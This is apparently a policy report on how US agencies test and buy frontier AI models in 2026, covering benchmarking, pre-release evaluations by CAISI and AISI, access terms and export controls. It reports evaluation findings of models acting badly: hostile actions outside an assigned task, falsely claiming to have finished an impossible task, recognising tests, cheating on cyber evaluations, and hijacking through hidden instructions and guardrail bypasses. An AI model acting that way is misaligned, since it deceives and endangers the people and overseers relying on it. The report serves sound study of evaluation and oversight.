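Software like the evaluation harness the department sought early in 2026 could run an office's questions on each new version overnight. Repeating the questions regularly after deployment is called continuous benchmarking, and the benefits office could do this with its 200 claims.

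Preparing the tests takes longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the department had no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. It proposed a central library of tests written for particular missions and commands, and adding $10 million to an existing $10 million testing and research budget. Some of the money would pay for running the tests, because models that reason at length cost far more to benchmark. Vendors would have to take part before winning a contract, so some of the work would be done outside the 30 days.

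How often to repeat the tests is an open question, which the Federation asks the department to study in its proposal. The number of questions in each test also matters. If a model answers 90% of 500 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. A weekly test of that size could easily miss a one-point fall in accuracy, which would mean 10,000 more mistakes a year on a million claims.

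Automated tests also leave out the people who use the model. The Federation's proposal describes a programme at DARPA, the military research agency, in which expert pilots could override an AI flying aircraft in simulated combat. The pilots often took over too early because they distrusted the AI's unfamiliar tactics. Testing the AI alone would not have revealed this problem. In an office, the opposite mistake is probably more common, with staff accepting an answer they should have checked.

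The number of AI agents on GenAI.mil also makes testing harder. By April, users had built more than 100,000 of these programs, which use a model to carry out a series of steps on their own. Each agent depends on instructions that a user wrote and tried out on a particular model. When the department replaces that model, some agents may behave differently, and a central set of test questions can cover only a few of them. Users could test the agents they built, but many of these users are not programmers, and some will have changed jobs.

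### Starting with limited use

An agency can also meet a deadline by releasing the new version to a few people, or for a few tasks, while it keeps testing. The preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil was similar. The platform's version of ChatGPT launched with chat, files and custom assistants, and the department planned to add other features over time.

A preview may also determine whether the department has met its own target. If Gemini's preview began four weeks before the general release in late April, some users had the model about a month after its commercial release. Hegseth's memorandum does not define "deployed", so officials could count that as meeting the target. This would be a sensible way to read the deadline, because it rewards getting a model to its first users quickly and lets the department decide later about everyone else.

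The approach works only if the first users resemble the later ones. People who volunteer for a preview tend to be keen and skilled, and they are more likely than later users to notice a wrong answer or work around it. A small group will not show how the service performs with a million users, or produce many examples of a rare fault. Managers also have to record the errors and decide in advance how many would stop the wider release, because some staff will already depend on the new version by the end of the preview.

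Limited use leaves the excluded tasks untested. An agency that uses a model only for travel forms and internal memos for two months will learn a good deal about how the model handles those tasks, but almost nothing about whether it can safely help an intelligence analyst judge a threat. That job will need its own tests, however long the preview lasts.

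## Do tests before release tell agencies about the model they will use?

An agency can save time by relying on early tests only if those tests describe the model it ends up using. Published results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that early tests show fairly well what a model could do if misused, but are a poor guide to how it will behave with an agency's own instructions, tools and files. Early tests have also led developers to fix serious flaws, which helps later customers even if nobody tells them about the fixes.

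### What government evaluators tested

The most detailed accounts from 2025 are about security and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. This helped its team learn how the product worked. The team later attacked the released version and found two flaws that, combined with a way of misleading the agent, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

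Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It worked from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI gave it unfinished safeguards, internal policy documents and models with some guardrails removed. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. Anthropic gave both institutes similar access for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). One of the institutes' attacks led Anthropic to redesign its filters instead of just blocking that attack.

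The best-documented tests of 2026 measured what models can do and how they behave. The Claude results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The others come from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Evaluator | Version tested | Main published result |
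|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Pre-release | Took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | AISI | Pre-release | No unprompted sabotage of safety research in 297 scenarios |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | "Representative launch checkpoint" and one with fewer refusals | Took over the same simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | The same two | No broad rise in biological abilities that matter to national security |
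| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Pre-release | Took hostile actions outside its task in 60 of 499 simulations |

Private evaluators had little time with the same releases. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 for about a week. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

### Later versions of the same model

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train and adjust it. Evaluators may receive one checkpoint and customers another. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint, which took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before,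 in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests and found that the early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. Epoch AI thinks that people who argued Mythos Preview was no great advance on GPT-5.5 were partly relying on results for the wrong version. A purchasing office comparing two bids could make the same mistake.

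The GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio tested also "differ slightly from the deployed model", according to OpenAI, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final model. Models can change after release too. OpenAI warned that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may not match the scores it published at launch.

A new minor version can behave very differently from the last one. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If Anthropic's figures are right, a British agency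 that relied on AISI's results for Mythos 5 would have expected Mythos 5.1 to behave worse than it does.

### An agency's instructions, tools and safeguards

Even if the model stays the same, the agency will put it inside a larger system. Its staff write standing instructions, connect the model to databases and decide what it may do without asking. OpenAI measured the effect of one such instruction, a policy that tells the model when to get the user's approval, for example before some purchases. It ran the tests in realistic workplace software and included deliberate traps. The table shows how often OpenAI found an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a leak of private data.

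| Model | Without the approval policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for all three GPT-5.6 models but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra. Sol did slightly better than Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it. An agency that replaced OpenAI's default policy with its own could not assume that either column applied to its system.

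AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is a more extreme example. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 12% of runs where the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, the model took hostile actions outside the exercise, such as trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. The rate fell to 0.4% when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The lower rate is encouraging for an agency that writes careful instructions, but an agency that writes vague ones would have learned very little about its own risk from a test with careful instructions.

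A model's results also depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text it processes) it is allowed to use. AISI capped one set of cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens but allowed up to 100 million in its simulated networks. It said the lower cap understates what models can do. An agency that limits usage to save money may likewise get worse results than a published test suggests.

Some faults are in the product rather than the model. OpenAI says AISI's 2025 tests of its complete system found settings that let harmful content through without triggering the filters. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them. Testers can also get settings wrong. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of medical tests that it had misconfigured. A government hospital that used the system card to choose a model in the 19 days between launch and the correction would have relied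 on the wrong scores.

### Hacking tests and office work

Most of the government results in the first table are about hacking or other dangerous behaviour. None measures accuracy on benefit claims or intelligence summaries, and a model that improves at one kind of work may not improve at another. GPT-5.5 passed 93% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 73% for GPT-5.4, but its score on a biochemistry test rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%.

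GPT-5.5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on a test of honesty. OpenAI reported that when Apollo Research gave the models an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The benefits office would care much more about this result than about the hacking score, because it wouldn't want a model to claim it had checked a document that was missing from the file. But the office would have to test for this fault itself, because Apollo's test used a programming task rather than a benefit claim.

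Hacking tests don't always reliably show how well a model can hack, either. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. CAISI's preliminary estimate of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

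Developers' own tests are sometimes closer to an agency's work. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on OpenAI's test of tasks for clinicians, compared with 60.5 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score would give a government hospital a reason to try GPT-6 Astra, but the hospital couldn't use it to estimate how many mistakes the model would make with its records.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators look for signs of recognition in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research found such signs in 27.7% of samples from GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, it found them in 41.1% of samples at the same level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest level. Apollo therefore considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weak evidence in either direction. AISI found that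 all four Claude models in its sabotage study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

Recognizing a test does not always change the result. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to coding models and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each. Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% for the several models that had done the original work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed signs of recognizing a test, the reduction was about 57%, so recognizing tests doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement. However, a model could recognize a test without writing anything about it.

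A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after the AISI evaluation in which models sent deceptive emails to real people, researchers were unsure how far an agent had believed the scenario was fictional. AISI also doesn't know whether GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets because it suspected a simulation. If it did, and if it would recognize a real target in ordinary use, the 12% figure overstates the danger in such use.

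Purchasing agencies have one advantage in testing a model, because they can use copies of their real work. Old benefit claims in their usual format should look more like ordinary use than an invented story about a secret laboratory. Agencies would still have to avoid obvious signs of a test, such as a file name containing the word "test".

### What buyers can see

CAISI and AISI both tested GPT-5.5 before release, but buyers learned much more from AISI's results. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's success rates and margins of error. On the hardest individual hacking tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time, give or take 15.9 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time. The card's summaries of CAISI's work report that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on cyber tests, but they include no scores to show how much better.

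This was before the June order set up classified cyber tests. AISI wasn't writing for buyers either. It describes its work with developers as helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping companies strengthen their systems.

Buyers can learn a lot from published evaluations. DeepSeek's report made its V4 model look competitive with leading American models, but CAISI found that it did worse on some tests DeepSeek had not featured. The developer of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had not reported how often attackers could hijack it through emails, documents and calendar entries, and CAISI measured this. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can run the exact version CAISI tested. American agencies may not want Chinese models, but the same kind of report on an American open-weight model would avoid the problem of changing checkpoints.

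For closed models, government evaluators could share results with cleared purchasing staff. The central library of military tests proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would also track each model's results across versions. The proposal includes workshops to teach procurement officers how to use these results. Without that training, an officer might not know whether a high cyber score was a reason to buy a model or to avoid it.

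### What early tests achieve

Supporters of early testing can reply that a test can be imperfect and still be useful, because getting a flaw fixed matters more than describing it perfectly. The changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 reached every customer, including agencies that never saw a test report. CAISI said its work had led to concrete security improvements at both companies. These accounts all come from participants with reason to present the work as a success, but they are more convincing than general praise because they describe specific faults and repairs.

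Later testers can also build on the early work. CAISI used what it learned from early access to attack the released ChatGPT Agent. An attack that works on an early version can become a standard check for later ones, as when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attacks from previous rounds. CAISI's May agreements also allow it to test models after deployment, according to ExecutiveGov, so it could repeat its early tests on the product that agencies buy.

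Both companies concluded that ongoing work is more useful than a single test before launch. This supports early access, but it also means an agency should not treat one early result as final. Safeguards change quickly. For some kinds of request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

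### Which questions an agency can answer early

Pre-release tests are most useful for deciding how carefully to handle a model. If an early checkpoint can break into a simulated network, the final one probably can too, unless the developer adds safeguards that stop it. The agency can then limit who uses the model and keep it away from sensitive systems. A failed attempt is much less informative. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second simulated attack, but the next one could.

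Early tests can also help an agency choose which models to try. An office that wants a model to read email from the public should care whether hidden instructions in a message can hijack it. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 tries at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is a good reason to try Astra first, but neither rate is a good estimate of the risk in the office's own email system, where the model may have different permissions and filters.

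An agency still needs acceptance testing on the final system to check how accurate the model is on the agency's own work and how it behaves with the agency's instructions and tools. An intelligence office also has to check whether summaries leave out doubts in the original reports. A developer could run some of these tests before release if the agency supplied realistic examples, but the agency should repeat at least a sample of them on the version it receives.

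Evaluators can still only guess how large that sample should be. To find out, they could run the same tests on the early checkpoint, the version at launch and the system an agency has set up. Comparing the first two sets of results would show how much the model had changed, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the agency's setup. They would need more than ten attempts at each task, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% requires about 40 attempts with each version.

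SecureBio plans to repeat its GPT-5.5 tests, which would be a useful start. If results for a dozen releases barely changed between the early checkpoint and the launch version, agencies could safely reuse most of their early testing.

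## Do access terms change when vendors release models?

In the summer of 2026, the general launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13 days at the US government's request, and the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. We found no public case in which a deployment deadline or an overlap period changed the date of a public release, although either could change when government customers get a model.

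### How each kind of term could move a release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and wants 40 days to test it before showing it to partners. The effect of giving the government pre-release access depends on when that access begins.

| Arrangement | Government gets the model | Partners get the model | Time for the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government access | Never | Day 40 | 40 days |
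| 30 days during the developer's tests | Day 10 | Day 40 | 40 days |
| 30 days after the developer's tests | Day 40 | Day 70 | Up to 70 days |
| 90 days, starting at once | Day 0 | Day 90 | Up to 90 days |

If officials get access during the developer's own tests, the developer will still want to fix any fault it finds after day 10, and each fix changes the model that officials are already examining. To hand over a settled version, the developer would have to make its main repairs in 10 days instead of 40 or postpone the launch. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models under the August framework, which makes this choice harder to avoid. A developer with a rival about to launch will probably keep its launch date and cut its tests, while one with a comfortable lead can wait.

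In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the order's 30-day period.

The Department of War's deadline starts at public release, so it limits the time for work on the government version but does not directly shorten the tests a developer runs before release. A vendor can gain time by starting the government version before the public launch, or by delaying the launch. If the government version needs 45 days and the public one is ready now, waiting 15 days would meet the 30-day target, but few companies would give up two weeks of commercial sales to do that.

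A limited preview lets a vendor gain time while selling to selected customers, because the vendor can argue that the 30 days have not begun. For GPT-5.6, the deadline would have been July 26 counting from the preview and August 8 counting from the general release. OpenAI's own service met both dates and the Amazon and Microsoft government clouds missed both, so the choice of start date made no difference, though it would matter with a three-month preview.

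An overlap period affects when a vendor retires the old model more than when it releases the new one. If tests of the successor take longer than planned, the vendor can keep the old version running, unless it needs the chips for something else. Suppose it wants to retire a model on September 1, but the successor, a major version, will not pass its tests until August 20. The vendor can pay to run both until September 19 for a 30-day overlap, give agencies a shorter overlap, or release the successor before the tests are finished. GSA's draft requires only reasonable efforts, so it may allow the shorter overlap, which reduces the incentive to release early.

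### The draft order's 90 days

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* described a leaked draft with voluntary government access for up to 90 days. The draft wording in PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts those days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners". The signed order has a shorter period but counts it back from the same release.

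Trump reportedly worried that the draft would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). BGR reported that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, so the final 30 days was a compromise, though much closer to their figure than to the draft's.

If a developer finished a new version every 60 days and each review took 90 days, the second version would be ready a month before partners received the first. The developer could still release a model every 60 days if officials could review two at once, but each would be about three months old at release. With a 30-day review, officials would finish reviewing one version before the next arrived.

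Rivals outside the process could use a long delay to catch up. On July 17, CNBC reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely matched Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. This supports Trump's worry about competition, but it is not evidence that reviews caused the gap to close. The 90-day and 30-day periods were both maximums in a voluntary scheme, so the cut from 90 to 30 does not show that any developer gained 60 days.

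### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before its June 26 launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20 companies.

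The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the request to security concerns, citing an unnamed source, and noted that officials were still building their testing framework. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

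Staged releases were not new, however. In April, Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to selected partners, according to The Information's report on Altman's announcement to staff. Altman told staff the limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible. In public he called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day, according to the Center for American Progress. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* (2026) dates the general release to July 9, 13 days later than planned.

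*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards, and had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip for automated attacks. The company also concluded that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT‑5.6 models, did not reach the "critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's own safety policy.

The delay still allowed more tests. Outside experts continued attacking the safeguards during the preview, and OpenAI wanted to learn whether its filters were blocking legitimate work, which is hard to find out without real customers. Axios reported that CAISI also did more testing before the government cleared the broad launch. No known public account describes a fault that these extra tests uncovered, so it is hard to say whether the 13 days made the model safer.

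OpenAI did not say its own tests required the delay. It said such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept good tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks. It accepted the preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The preview also covered the cheaper models, Terra and Luna, so an agency that wanted Luna for routine forms had to wait even if officials were mainly worried about Sol.

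### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way through Fable 5's guardrails, according to PBS. The same day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

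US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the ban covered foreign employees of American companies. It also covered cyber defenders from international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone, so American customers lost access to the models too.

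The government did not publish the order. Anthropic said it cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic's understanding was that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

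Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter dated June 30, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

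The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic added safeguards before the controls ended. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The controls seem to have led to some extra safety work, but only after release, and most customers went without access for 19 days.

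Testing before release had not prevented the withdrawal. Anthropic said that US and UK government bodies had spent thousands of hours attacking both models before launch, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). If so, developers cannot assume that giving the government early access will protect a model from later restrictions, which weakens one reason to volunteer. But the threat of losing a product days after launch gives them a strong reason to look harder for ways around their own safeguards, whether or not officials take part.

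### Who chooses the first customers

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose who received their most powerful cyber models early, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. On July 17, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration now dictated this access, citing two people familiar with the matter. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts of this kind. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and a source expected officials to use it to decide which companies could have new models.

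A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The official called all testing and meetings voluntary.

Both accounts could be partly right, since the White House might choose the early partners and leave the general launch to the developer. But the official's denial also covered the "scope" of releases, which would normally include the choice of partners. OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous. The company said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios and O'Brien reported that the government approved the partners. Some later coverage made the story sound more settled than it was. The day after CNBC's report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the two companies' partner lists "now require government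 approval", though CNBC's source had been describing future releases.

By September, the White House had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which was relaying another outlet's report. The request may explain why Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access.

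If the report is accurate, American priority reduced the testing done before release. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it tested, so its absence is a loss. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argued that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help find flaws such as ways around safeguards.

### Has voluntary access become licensing?

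Adam Conner argues that the arrangement has become a form of licensing, first in an article for the Center for American Progress and then in an October Lawfare article whose title calls it a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". In the first article, he argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together let the President set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. He thinks the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted its restricted launch 14 days after those controls began.

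Some commentators with different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy institute, said that events had confirmed an earlier warning about involuntary approval of frontier models. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded that the administration had moved to create a licensing regime, despite stating in its order that it was not doing so.

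The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing suggests the opposite. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights read it as ruling out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but also thought the order built the "scaffolding" a mandatory system would need (*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). CSIS judged that the administration had "little appetite" to regulate the industry (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Both assessments predate the June 12 controls.

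The word "licence" fits the two cases differently. The Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but for exports, not for release. With GPT-5.6, no known rule made an open launch illegal, so OpenAI could in principle have refused, though at great risk given what had just happened to Anthropic. The critics' argument became stronger in December, when VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A process in which officials can reject a model is hard to call purely voluntary, unless the developers were free to ignore them.

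There is still a reasonable case for informal cooperation. Congress could take months to pass a law, whereas the White House arranged the GPT-5.6 preview within weeks, before its framework existed. Officials also loosened the limits as test results came in. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, told Axios that government involvement was "super important" but had to balance safety with broad access. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

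But informal decisions are hard to predict or challenge. The investor Mark Pincus, who has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A developer that does not know how long a review will take may set aside extra time for it, or launch before officials can object. The law firm Fenwick wrote in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that customers who depend on adopting models early could be put at a competitive disadvantage.

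Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours a statute because companies could cite its standard and courts could enforce it. A statute with a fixed time limit would probably help testing more than an informal process, because developers could plan their own tests around the review. A drawback of clear standards is that companies could "game" benchmarks to avoid regulation, as Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned Axios.

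### Purchasing power and export controls

If a government buyer refuses a model, the vendor can still sell it to everyone else. Export controls carry legal penalties and can affect a developer's whole business. In June, Anthropic faced both kinds of pressure. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) contrasted the Pentagon blacklist, which kept the company's models out of government use, with the Commerce Department licensing that kept them from foreigners. Anthropic launched new models while on the blacklist and withdrew them only when the Commerce Department acted.

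The request to OpenAI did not come from a purchasing office either. OpenAI sells to the government and presumably values that business, so purchasing power may have affected its decision, but the known accounts of the request mention security, not contracts. The events of June are therefore good evidence that the government can change release dates, but not that procurement terms do.

Procurement may have more influence over vendors that depend on government sales. Missing the 30-day target would be costly for a small company that earns most of its revenue from the Department of War, whereas a large developer could decide that its commercial launch matters more.

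### When a vendor's own tests argue for delay

Suppose a vendor discovers that its new model sometimes invents coordinates when it reads a map. The vendor can postpone the launch for all customers without missing the Department of War's 30-day target, because the 30 days start at launch. But it may lose the next contract to a rival with a newer model.

The vendor is in a worse position if the fault matters mainly to the military. It might release the model to the public, few of whom need exact coordinates, and spend another six weeks repairing the government version. The repairs would make it miss the 30-day target, and Hegseth's memorandum has no exception for them. A contracting office could still accept the vendor's reasons, unless it had made the target a pass-or-fail requirement.

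The June order leaves the planned release date to the developer but does not protect this vendor from an agency's penalties for late delivery. The GSA draft is more favorable because a vendor can postpone a successor and still provide the overlap by keeping the old version running. That benefit is a side effect of counting the overlap from the old model's retirement, and the agency could still buy from another vendor.

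Standard terms for federal purchases of commercial products have long excused delays outside a contractor's control, including those the government causes. A delay caused by an export-control order might qualify, but one caused by a vendor's own decision to keep testing probably would not, unless the contract listed that reason. No published early-access term found so far clearly protects a vendor that delays for more testing.

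An agency could fairly easily write a contract clause that pauses the 30-day period when a vendor reports a serious fault, shows the agency the test results and keeps the previous version available. The agency would need the results because a vendor short of chips might otherwise falsely claim a safety problem. It would also need to limit the pause, since its staff would be using an older model that may have faults of its own.

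### Evidence that would settle the question

To find out whether access terms lengthen or shorten testing, researchers would need several dates for each model: when the developer settled on the version, when the government and other testers received it, when they finished testing, and when the developer planned to launch. They would also need a record of changes made to the model after the handover. Developers could publish most of this in their system cards.

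The best comparison would be between models the government reviews and similar, unreviewed models from the same developer, before and after the framework took effect in August. If reviewed models waited longer and the developer used the time to find and fix more faults, pre-release access would have lengthened testing. If they waited longer but had no additional tests, access would only have delayed their release. If developers instead began their main tests on less finished versions or gave outside evaluators fewer days, the terms would probably have constrained testing.

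Too few figures have been published so far to answer this question. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 before the June order, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra after it, but the two organizations run different tests, and OpenAI may have had reasons unrelated to the order for the shorter period.

The most useful evidence on deployment deadlines would be in procurement files. Researchers could check whether vendors with a 30-day commitment ran fewer tests on their government versions than vendors without one, and whether agencies found more faults in the first months of use. The files might also show whether a bidder ever lost a contract because it asked for more time to test.

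## Who bears the risk when a model changes or is withdrawn?

The agency bears most of the risk that a new version will do its work badly, because no published early-access term lets it keep the old version for as long as it needs. Vendors take on a different risk when they promise to deliver versions they have not finished. Better terms could divide both risks more fairly, but they would have done little about the two best-documented interruptions of 2026, in which agencies lost access to Anthropic's models because of decisions by their own government.

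### A new version that does worse

Standard federal terms for commercial products let an agency reject a product that does not conform to the contract, or have the vendor correct it at no extra charge. Whether a model conforms depends on what the agency ordered. If the benefits office ordered "the vendor's current model", the new version conforms despite its mistakes on survivors' claims. If the office had required at least 85% accuracy on those claims, the new version would not have conformed, since it got at least nine of the 40 wrong.

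A vendor will want such a requirement to allow for chance. In the example, one version was right and the other wrong on 24 of the 200 claims. If the versions were equally accurate, the new one would still score lower about 42% of the time, so a vendor could not safely let the office reject any version that scored lower. If the office could reject a version only when it got at least 10 fewer claims right, an equally accurate version would fail about 3% of the time. That rule would have missed the problem with survivors' claims, because the new version did slightly better overall. The contract should therefore list the types of claim that the office will check separately.

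The office also pays to test each version. It has already marked the old version's answers, so each release leaves 200 new answers to mark. At 20 answers a day and one release every 60 days, marking takes about 60 working days a year. GSA's March draft would make the contractor supply testing tools, but the office would still pay its own staff. It could halve the work by skipping every other version, unless a deployment deadline applied to every version.

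### Protests over a speed criterion

A buyer that scores bidders on speed may also have to defend that criterion. A bidder that considers a requirement unfair can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts and normally has 100 days to decide. A timely protest generally stops the agency from going ahead until GAO decides, unless the agency can show an urgent need. If a new model comes out every 60 days, the model at the centre of the competition could be out of date before GAO rules.

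Federal law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require. The Department of War could probably justify a strict 30-day requirement for a tool that defends networks against new attacks. It would have a harder time justifying one for software that fills in travel forms, especially if the requirement excluded a bidder that used the extra days for testing. A sliding scale would be easier to defend because it excludes nobody.

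The department can avoid some protests by using "other transactions", flexible agreements that fall outside the usual procurement rules and that GAO reviews much less closely. No solicitation is known to have used the 30-day criterion, so it is unsurprising that no public protest over it has been found.

### How agencies lost Claude

Other agencies also lost access to Anthropic's Claude because of the dispute that kept it off GenAI.mil. The most detailed public account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet do either safely.

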